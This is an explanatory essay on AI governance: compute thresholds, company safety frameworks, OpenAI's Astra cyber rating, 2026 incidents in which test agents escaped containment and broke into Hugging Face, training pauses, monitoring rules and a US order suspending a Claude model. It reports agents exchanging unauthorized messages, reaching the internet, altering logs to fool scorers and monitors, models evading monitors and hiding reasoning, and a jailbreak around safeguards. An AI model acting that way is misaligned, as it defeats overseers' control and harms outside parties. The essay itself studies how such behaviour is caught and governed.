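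The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by further training an earlier model, V3. DeepSeek reported that V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion parameters, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for that training, a third of the EU's threshold. Kolt and colleagues nevertheless name DeepSeek's R series alongside OpenAI's o series as reasoning models that gained new kinds of ability.

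None of the laws counts the compute that reasoning models use to work out their answers, which is tiny next to their training compute. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 400-billion-parameter model in the example would use 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning. That is less than a 400-millionth of its training compute. If regulators added it to the total, the total would barely change, even for a model that became much more capable by thinking for longer.

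Distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs, causes a bigger gap. Suppose a developer trains a 40-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens generated by the 400-billion-parameter model. Generating the tokens takes 8 × 10²³ FLOP and training on them takes 2.4 × 10²³. Even if both are counted, as the AI Act's recitals provide, the total is about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a thirty-fifth of the compute used to train the larger model. The smaller model would probably not match the larger one in everything, but it might come close on the subjects the tokens covered.

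New York's legislators saw this problem. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the law signed in December 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. The March amendments dropped that clause and brought the definition into line with California's.

### The case for a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that regulators should use compute as a first filter, to set aside the great majority of models and examine the rest with better tools, such as tests of dangerous abilities. Compute suits this role because it is easy to measure and developers know it early. They agreed that it is a crude guide to risk, and they didn't want it to determine what safeguards a model needs.

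Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast even for that. Hooker pointed to small models that beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, released the year before, and took about a fifth of the compute by the formula above. Hooker added that developers can improve a model after training, such as by letting it reason step by step or use tools, and predicted that fixed thresholds would miss important risks.

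Events have supported Hooker on the technical question. Reasoning models were only beginning to appear in 2024 and have since become a main route to better performance. But lawmakers have mostly used compute as Heim and Koessler recommended. SB 53 requires large developers to define their own capability thresholds and assess their models against them, and the compute threshold only determines who has to do so.

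The harm these weaknesses do depends on what the filter triggers. In California, a company flagged by mistake has to file a report, or at most write a risk plan and do regular assessments. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because a company with no frontier model has no duties under the law. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

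The EU has a better remedy for models that the threshold misses, since the Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold covers most of the powerful models without anyone having to argue about them, and officials can use their discretion to add others. But someone first has to notice that a small model has unusual abilities, and its developer may already have released it by then.

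### Lines that move with the frontier

Hooker suggested replacing fixed numbers with dynamic thresholds, such as a percentile of the models released in a given year, and combining compute with other measures of risk. A simple dynamic threshold would cover every model that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. This would keep the workload manageable. In Epoch AI's main projection, 235 models will have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, but only 11 models released that year will meet the one-tenth threshold.

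A relative threshold would also suit the purpose of some of the laws. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the systemic-risk class is for models among the most advanced at a given time, or with an equivalent impact. California's review is also meant to keep the definition at the frontier.

A model doesn't become less dangerous when somebody trains a bigger one. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, it can still do so years later, when more companies can afford to build one like it. A threshold set relative to the largest models would release such models from oversight just as they became common. A relative threshold makes sense for studying new abilities when they first appear, but a fixed one is better for a known danger, and it may have to come down as training becomes more efficient.

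A relative line would also depend heavily on the size of the largest training run, which a company may keep secret. Grok-3 is the largest run on Epoch AI's 2025 list, so a line at a tenth of the maximum would be 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and would cover six of the 25 models with numerical estimates. Without Grok-3, the largest would be Claude Opus 4, and the line would fall to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cover 18 of the remaining 24. A developer near the line could start training without knowing whether the law would apply, because that would depend on what its rivals trained in the meantime. Under SB 53, California's reviewers are supposed to favor definitions that companies can apply before training begins. Officials could meet that requirement by publishing the relative line once a year as a fixed number for the next 12 months.

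## Capability thresholds and companies' if-then commitments

Compute thresholds identify models for closer examination, but they don't determine what should happen when a model turns out to be dangerous. AI companies have tried to decide this in advance with capability thresholds, which are triggers based on what tests show a model can do. A company makes an if-then commitment when it promises that, if a model reaches such a threshold, the company will have specified safeguards in place or stop work.

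### Karnofsky's weapons example

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. His main example is chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make them, and few of those people want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would make that knowledge available to anyone who could use the model.

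The triggering capability, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is the ability to guide a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. This person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice gives such a person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent.

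The developer of a model with this ability must then offer it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the advice. It must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so well that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. Anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that can't meet both requirements should not release the model, or even store it, until it can. In practice, it would probably have to pause development as soon as there were signs that the tripwire was close.

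The ideal test would compare novices trying to make a weapon with the model's help to novices trying without it. Nobody can safely run that experiment, so Karnofsky describes substitutes. Novices can work in a laboratory with a harmless organism that presents similar difficulties. A human expert can play a future model over a chat service, which helps testers find the hardest steps and write quicker tests of them. The cheapest and most common method is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

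The cheap tests are easier than making a weapon, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be much help to a terrorist, but a model that does well may or may not be dangerous. A company can therefore leave a buffer by applying the safeguards when tests suggest that a model is near the tripwire. Testers also have to work hard to get the best performance out of a model, since a better prompt or extra tools may reveal an ability they missed. Models can sometimes recognize a test and behave differently, which makes the results less reliable.

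Like other triggers, the commitment contains no date, so people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can all support it. If such models never arrive, it should require little more than the tests. Companies still need forecasts to plan, because protecting a model against theft and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) can take a long time.

Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities in the long run. He thought governments might be ready to write tested commitments into law in about two years. Until then, a company could include an escape clause that let it drop its commitments if a rival that ignored them was close to building a more capable model.

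Two years later, the laws in California and New York still leave large developers to write the safety plans they must follow. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, had favored roughly this arrangement, arguing that companies would ignore promises nobody enforced and that governments didn't yet know enough to choose the thresholds.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

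A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems ...". A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out, from start to finish, "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person gives it only a broad goal. If a model meets either condition, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

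This wording is precise by the standards of the field, but OpenAI still has to judge how many systems count as "many" and how much protection makes one "hardened". OpenAI decides in advance which scores on automated tests would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold, and then weighs all the evidence. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate decides and can act without the group. The board can reverse the decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objected that OpenAI did not state how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

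Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage sensitive work, and one concerns automated research. A model reaches the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for up to five times what they cost. A doubling in the pace of AI progress also counts if automation is a plausible cause. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, the stronger measures it thinks the whole industry should take. It doesn't promise to follow the industry measures on its own.

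Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under its 2024 framework, according to Karnofsky, the company decided case by case which safeguards a level required, and if a model was not ready, it could hold the model back or add other protocols. Google DeepMind (2025) later narrowed the levels to the most serious threats and described applying safeguards before a model reaches a level. In April 2026 it added another set, Tracked Capability Levels, in certain areas.

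Much of what companies have committed to remains voluntary. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on its duties under California and EU law, and said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices the law does not require (OpenAI, 2026). A law that makes OpenAI follow its published safety plan may therefore not cover every promise in the framework.

### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

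OpenAI first had to apply its highest threshold in August 2026, to an unreleased model called Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It responded by isolating test environments, strengthening protection for the model's weights and widening monitoring. It also paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new security rules. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

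OpenAI then looked for better evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. But Astra might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system.

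On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra had refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. At first, only a small group of testers would be able to use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

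OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

The framework settled some questions in advance, but OpenAI made a fresh decision at every step:

| Step | Fixed in advance | Left to OpenAI's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | The wording of the threshold | Which tests to run, and how much evidence was enough |
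| Responding | A halt in development until OpenAI specified Critical safeguards | What those safeguards were, and which work met them |
| Releasing | Safeguards had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Whether they did |

OpenAI therefore measured the danger, chose the response and decided when to end that response, while preparing to sell shares to the public. It said that government agencies and AI safety organizations would also test Astra, but under the framework OpenAI's own leaders made the final decision.

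The framework called for a halt in development, but OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new rules. This may have complied with the framework, because the halt lasts only until OpenAI specifies Critical safeguards, and OpenAI announced new controls together with the warning. However, a halt may do little to restrain a company that can end it by writing new standards. The framework separately requires the safeguards to be good enough during development, but OpenAI also decides whether they are.

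It's also hard to tell how much of the delay was due to the threshold, because OpenAI had already paused some training and tightened security in response to a breach in July. Other OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, Fortune (2026) reported. The threshold's clearest effect was on monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company began monitoring all use of Astra with tools once it determined that the model might be Critical. Before that, it had required monitoring only for training and tests.

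Still, the threshold probably made OpenAI respond sooner. OpenAI acted when it could not rule out the danger, 25 days before it confirmed the rating. It also did not have to debate in August whether such an ability was serious, because it had decided that when it wrote the framework. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and how hard it is for companies to verify that their models behave as intended.

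On August 18, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework while it still applied and many Astra projects were still on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In April 2025, the company had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra came before the update. The measures OpenAI announced on August 18 were stricter than before, and it presented the rewrite as part of a general tightening of its standards. But a company that can change a rule while it is binding can also loosen it, which is why Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to be slow to change.

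### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic was the first of the three companies to publish such a framework, in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed it "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that this meant pausing if Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, six months before OpenAI's warning about Astra.

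Anthropic argued in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the danger to society depends on all AI developers together. If one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

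In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. One was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were so easy that passing them did not show that the risk was high. The company had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear. More powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

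Another reason was that governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. The company also doubted that it could build the strongest safeguards alone. RAND had said that the level of security needed to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is ahead of everyone else with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, unless it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its rivals at that level have contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Anthropic expects that it often won't know whether either situation applies. And if every company promised only to match the others, each could wait for another to improve its safeguards first. In April,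 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it also remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which it could have done without a policy.

Semafor described the change as replacing a "binary trigger" with more flexible responses. It quoted an Anthropic board member who contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Ulysses did so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi concluded that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but thought withdrawing them openly was more honest than quietly breaking them later.

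The revision looks in some ways like time inconsistency. Anthropic had made its promise partly to influence other companies, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. By 2026 Anthropic had already gained much of that influence, while the disadvantages of a pause still lay ahead. A government that promises not to protect houses on a flood plain is in a similar position once people have decided where to build.

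Karnofsky had already discussed the problem of careless rivals in 2024. The old policy was also getting closer to having an effect. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic had reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research.

The update can also be defended. Anthropic learned only from experience how unclear its test results would be. It had always expected to need help from governments at the higher thresholds, and a company has good reason to reconsider a plan when help it relied on doesn't come. Anthropic had also never fully defined the safeguards for its higher levels. As it pointed out, it could have defined them in a way that was easy to satisfy, which would have been less honest than updating the policy.

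However, these reasons support a smaller change than the one Anthropic made. An escape clause like the one Karnofsky described would have dealt with careless rivals while keeping the pause as the default. OpenAI's framework has such a clause. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that it announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic could also have responded to unclear test results by applying safeguards earlier, as it had been doing. The revision therefore seems partly a response to new evidence and partly the kind of retreat that Kydland and Prescott's theory predicts.

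The Astra case is some evidence against the argument about rivals. OpenAI slowed its work for weeks while Anthropic did not. Axios reported that, days before OpenAI's August 18 announcement, Anthropic had said its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards it had set out. OpenAI still released its most capable model in early September, so a leading company can evidently survive a short delay. But Anthropic was worried about a pause that might last until somebody invented better safeguards, and the Astra delay was too short to show whether a company could survive that.

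### Thresholds from 2020

Some critics think companies have already ignored the thresholds that mattered most. In 2020, someone might have written a commitment to pause AI development if a model appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things, or come close enough that people argue about it, and development has continued. These critics say companies should act as if they had made such a commitment, and pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and those safeguards are in place.

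The argument points to a real weakness in if-then commitments. When a model reaches a threshold, its developer can usually find a reason to think the threshold was too low. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. In October 2024 the company turned that threshold into a "checkpoint", which would lead to more tests but no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards. Anthropic said it no longer thought abilities at that level required the stricter safeguards. It may have been right, but it had an interest in reaching that conclusion because it would have had to pay for the safeguards.

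But it's easy to choose wise thresholds for 2020 with hindsight, and people at the time might equally have chosen the bar exam. The promises are also imagined, so we can learn little from them about whether companies keep the ones they publish. Companies' record on those is mixed. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, as its policy required, and in August 2026 OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra. Both companies took precautions without waiting for certainty. But Anthropic described its safeguards as affordable, and OpenAI's delay lasted weeks. Anthropic withdrew the promise that could have stopped it for much longer.

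Another problem with the proposed pause is that it would last until safety researchers agreed on which safeguards are sufficient. They currently disagree, so it might never end. A company facing such a pause would have a strong reason to deny that its model had crossed the threshold.

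## Pausing AI training after an incident

It is harder for a company to explain away an incident that harms somebody else than to dispute whether a test result crosses a threshold. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI paused part of its training, and Anthropic did the same after incidents of its own. Both companies decided what to pause, and for how long, only after the incidents.

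### Sixty-eight days

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives enough dates to measure the response lag. The technical report published with it also describes a June alert that led to nothing.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent left the first unauthorized message for other agents | Nothing |
| Late May | One team saw agents using the messages and reaching the internet without permission | Work continued |
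| June 27 | A security monitor raised an alert, and staff traced it to a test of hacking skills | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Another alert followed an outage | Opened a security incident, took the affected system offline and resumed tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because it did not know |
| July 19 | A third alert led staff to the agents' activity | Began stopping tests the same day |

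The decisive alert came 68 days after the first message. Once staff understood what was happening, OpenAI took only about a day to decide and act. But at least one team had known for more than seven weeks before the alert that agents were breaking the rules, and the signal had not reached anyone who both understood it and had the power to stop the work. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the messages or what they meant.

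The June alert came closest. Two weeks before agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, staff correctly found that agents in the test were misusing an internal system, but they saw no need to stop it. The agents were supposed to be hacking, so an alert about hacking may have looked normal.

If OpenAI had had a rule to stop work after any unapproved internet access, the rule would have applied in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. Stopping then might also have made the model safer, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack.

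OpenAI also restarted too soon. Its staff closed the weaknesses they had found on July 5 and 6, and by July 8 agents had found another way onto the internet. A release condition that required staff to explain the agents' behavior, as well as repair the damage, would probably have kept the tests paused longer.

Rules like these are easy to write in hindsight. Agents do many odd things in training, and if a company stopped work for each one, its researchers would soon demand a looser rule. But OpenAI itself accepts that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

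Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face announced a breach on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether its data was affected. On July 20, a week after the worst of the attack, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

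### What stopped and what continued

On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training runs depended on, and then restored it with tighter restrictions. Staff went through the affected projects one by one to decide which could resume. More pauses followed at both companies:

| Company | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
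| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 26 |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some of it |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, after a new incident on September 20 | About a month |

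During OpenAI's summer pause, the company continued smaller training runs, tests, other research and product work, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Forlini describes it as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety. The company had already made a smaller pause for a similar reason. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, describes cutting off staff access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught.

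It is unclear how much of the summer's slowdown the break-in caused. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and the company was also responding to signs that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that the shutdown on July 20 led to a sharp fall in the company's reinforcement learning, because many projects relied on the same service. The restrictions of August 7 applied only to Astra. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 percent for Astra-class models but rose by 17.2 percent for other models, which made up for about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

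Moving work to other models may have been safe, since the restrictions were meant to keep Astra out of weakly protected environments. But the restrictions did little to slow AI progress. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion, noting that its researchers will find other uses for computing power that a new control frees up.

Anthropic said in August that it did not need to pause training, but by early September it had disclosed several pauses, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. The pauses followed three incidents that Anthropic had made public in July, in which models took unauthorized actions during tests. The company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by the time of the announcement, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending a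 manual review or better monitoring tools.

Anthropic's disclosure also shows that it and OpenAI were both holding back some of their work that summer. OpenAI's delay of Astra is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed about whether a company can viably pause while its main competitor carries on.

Reports of another OpenAI pause in September were correct. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI described the restart on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The company had moved training into offline environments and had its strongest models attack the barriers, which exposed further weaknesses.

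OpenAI had also attacked its own environments during the summer pause, and a model still got out on September 20. Such tests are a better basis for restarting than a list of repairs because they can reveal faults nobody has seen yet, though they can't show that none are left.

### Who should decide when to restart

No published rule set the length of any of these pauses or the conditions for ending them. OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment, meaning that its models behave as intended, before starting the largest run. It did not say how much would be enough.

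Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the pauses but called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of slowdowns that each company decides on as it goes (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). He also thought companies should use the extra time to build serious preventive controls, which still seemed to be missing.

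Other companies can't plan around an ad hoc pause, because they don't know what would lead a rival to stop or for how long. Outsiders also can't easily check such a pause. The public learned about Anthropic's pauses from Anthropic, after most of the work had restarted.

The companies argue for relying on judgment partly because people know so little in advance. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, makes this argument most fully. It describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. If researchers don't know what a new model will do, they can't easily specify beforehand which safeguards it will need. OpenAI expects its view of the necessary safeguards to change as it learns more.

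A rigid pause could also stop work that makes AI safer. Pachocki argues that progress on alignment has usually come with general progress in AI, and that people will need powerful models to defend against other AI systems. During the summer, OpenAI chose to move safety and alignment projects into the new secure environments first. A rule that stopped all training for a fixed period would have delayed those projects too.

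But Pachocki doesn't want to rely on judgment forever. His essay calls for "widely mandated safety bars" that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce, and he expects voluntary slowdowns to become common until they exist. Anthropic has asked for a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of AI development. Both companies agree with much of what Adler wants, and the dispute is mostly about what to do until such measures are in place.

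The arguments for relying on judgment are strongest when a company is deciding which projects to pause and when to restart them, but they are a weaker defense of leaving the conditions for restarting unspecified. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual job. A company that can set such criteria for its engineers can at least try to set them for restarting a training run, and openly revise them if they turn out to be wrong.

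Staff judgment was worst on the first decision, whether to stop at all. On June 27, the on-call staff had the relevant facts but let the test continue. OpenAI has since made a rule for that decision.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a real danger

OpenAI described the rule when it announced its new safeguards on August 18. Detectors first inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. These use more computing power and examine the model's actions, its available reasoning, and what it did before and after. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting the activity.

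If the monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If everyone meets both time limits, a pause should begin within about an hour.

The main change under the new rule is that work stops unless staff can show that nothing is wrong. In June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The June alert was accurate, so they could not have shown it to be false. If the monitors had given it the highest priority, the new rule would have required a pause two weeks before the break-in.

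Pausing is a sensible default because a missed breach can cost far more than an unnecessary pause. Suppose an unnecessary pause wastes $50,000 of computing time and letting a real breach continue costs $5 million. Pausing is then the cheaper choice whenever the chance that the alarm is real is above about 1 percent, so staff who are 95 percent sure that an alarm is false should still pause. These numbers are only illustrative, but experts who spoke to Fortune estimated the computing cost of investigating the July incident alone at $4 million to $15 million.

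By the same calculation, if a long pause wasted $5 million, as much as the breach would cost, staff should pause only when the alarm was more likely real than not. A strict default therefore suits the first few hours, when staff can find out more at little expense. A pause of several weeks requires better evidence, or a release condition that lets the company restart early when the evidence is good.

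Monitoring takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20 percent to the inference compute being monitored (the computing power models use to produce their outputs), though the share varies a lot between tasks. Apart from Astra, the monitoring requirement covers only reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, so the estimate does not apply to everything OpenAI runs.

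OpenAI believes that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face, which would have left plenty of time to stop them. But OpenAI had used the incident to make these monitors better at spotting the same kinds of behavior, so their success on this case is weak evidence that they would catch the next one. OpenAI also had monitors before July, but they didn't help because it had not applied them to these tests.

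Nolan overstates the response by calling it an "automatic pause". The trigger and the default are fixed, but people still have to carry out the pause, and they might be asleep or reluctant to interrupt an expensive run. Staff could also learn to dismiss alerts quickly if false alarms are frequent. OpenAI is writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Its eventual goal is a fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

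### Stops that need nobody

Anthropic already has a tool that scans a model's actions as they happen and, without waiting for anyone, blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape from or exploit the test environment. It then ends the task and alerts a person, according to Nolan.

Anthropic's trigger acts without waiting for staff to decide. It ends only one task, and the rest of the training continues. Because a false alarm wastes only that task, Anthropic can set a low threshold for the trigger. OpenAI's rule can stop a whole training run, which is a good reason to give people half an hour to check for a mistake. However, ending a single task would not have been enough in July, because about 700 agents took part in the attack and helped one another.

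The September incident showed how much OpenAI had improved, but also that an automatic stop can fail. OpenAI's monitors flagged the model's behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. An automatic system should then have ended the run, but it failed, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. These times come from OpenAI's report on the incident, as quoted in Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Forkast is a news site with AI-written articles, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reported that the shutdown failed.

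In the summer, OpenAI took 68 days to respond to the first unauthorized message. In September it took less than three hours, nearly all of it spent stopping the run. If the alert had the highest priority, staff should have paused the run about two hours sooner under the 30-minute rule. Having both an automatic and a manual stop should be safer than having either alone, but only if staff don't wait for the automatic one to work.

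Automatic stops can also cause trouble in the systems around them. OpenAI reported that a circuit breaker, a mechanism that halts an activity when something passes a limit, had paused part of its scheduling of computing power. Other automated systems interacted badly with the pause, and some customers' requests to OpenAI's developer service slowed down or failed for about 30 minutes. That fault was minor, but a company that wants to shut down a training run automatically has to know what else depends on that run.

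Both kinds of stop also depend on the monitors detecting the problem. After the September incident, OpenAI found other attempts by the model to reach the internet that the monitors had never flagged. Many of OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and Pachocki warns that this method is becoming less reliable. Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning, and they are getting better at manipulating what they do write.

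Records of agents' actions can be misleading too. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, studied the July attack and told Fortune that agents had put a lot of effort into altering the logs of their actions. According to Forlini, the agents were trying to fool the program that scored their test. The altered logs could also have misled a security monitor that relied on them.

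## Government powers to stop an AI model

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause. In June, though, the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that customers were already using. The government used export controls because no AI law gave it this power. Members of Congress, Anthropic and the state of California have since proposed laws that describe when a government may stop a model. Most of these proposals would allow officials to act after certain events but not require them to.

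### Eighteen days without Fable

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are versions of the same model. Anthropic sold Fable to the public with safeguards against hacking and other misuse. It gave a smaller group access to Mythos, which lacks some of those safeguards, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, within days of Fable's release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic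 shut off both models for every customer worldwide because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

The warning had come from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards that let them use the model to find security flaws in software and show how to exploit them. Anthropic disputed that this was serious. As Anthropic understood it, the method was to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

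The Commerce Department withdrew the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

The best argument for the order comes from Anthropic's earlier caution. In April it had limited Mythos to a small group of partners because the model was so good at finding security holes, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo. If anyone could get past Fable's safeguards, the public would have abilities that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release widely. Unlike a successful attack on a hospital's computers, the order could be undone, and the government later reversed it. Officials who had just received a worrying report therefore had good reason to stop access for a few days while experts investigated.

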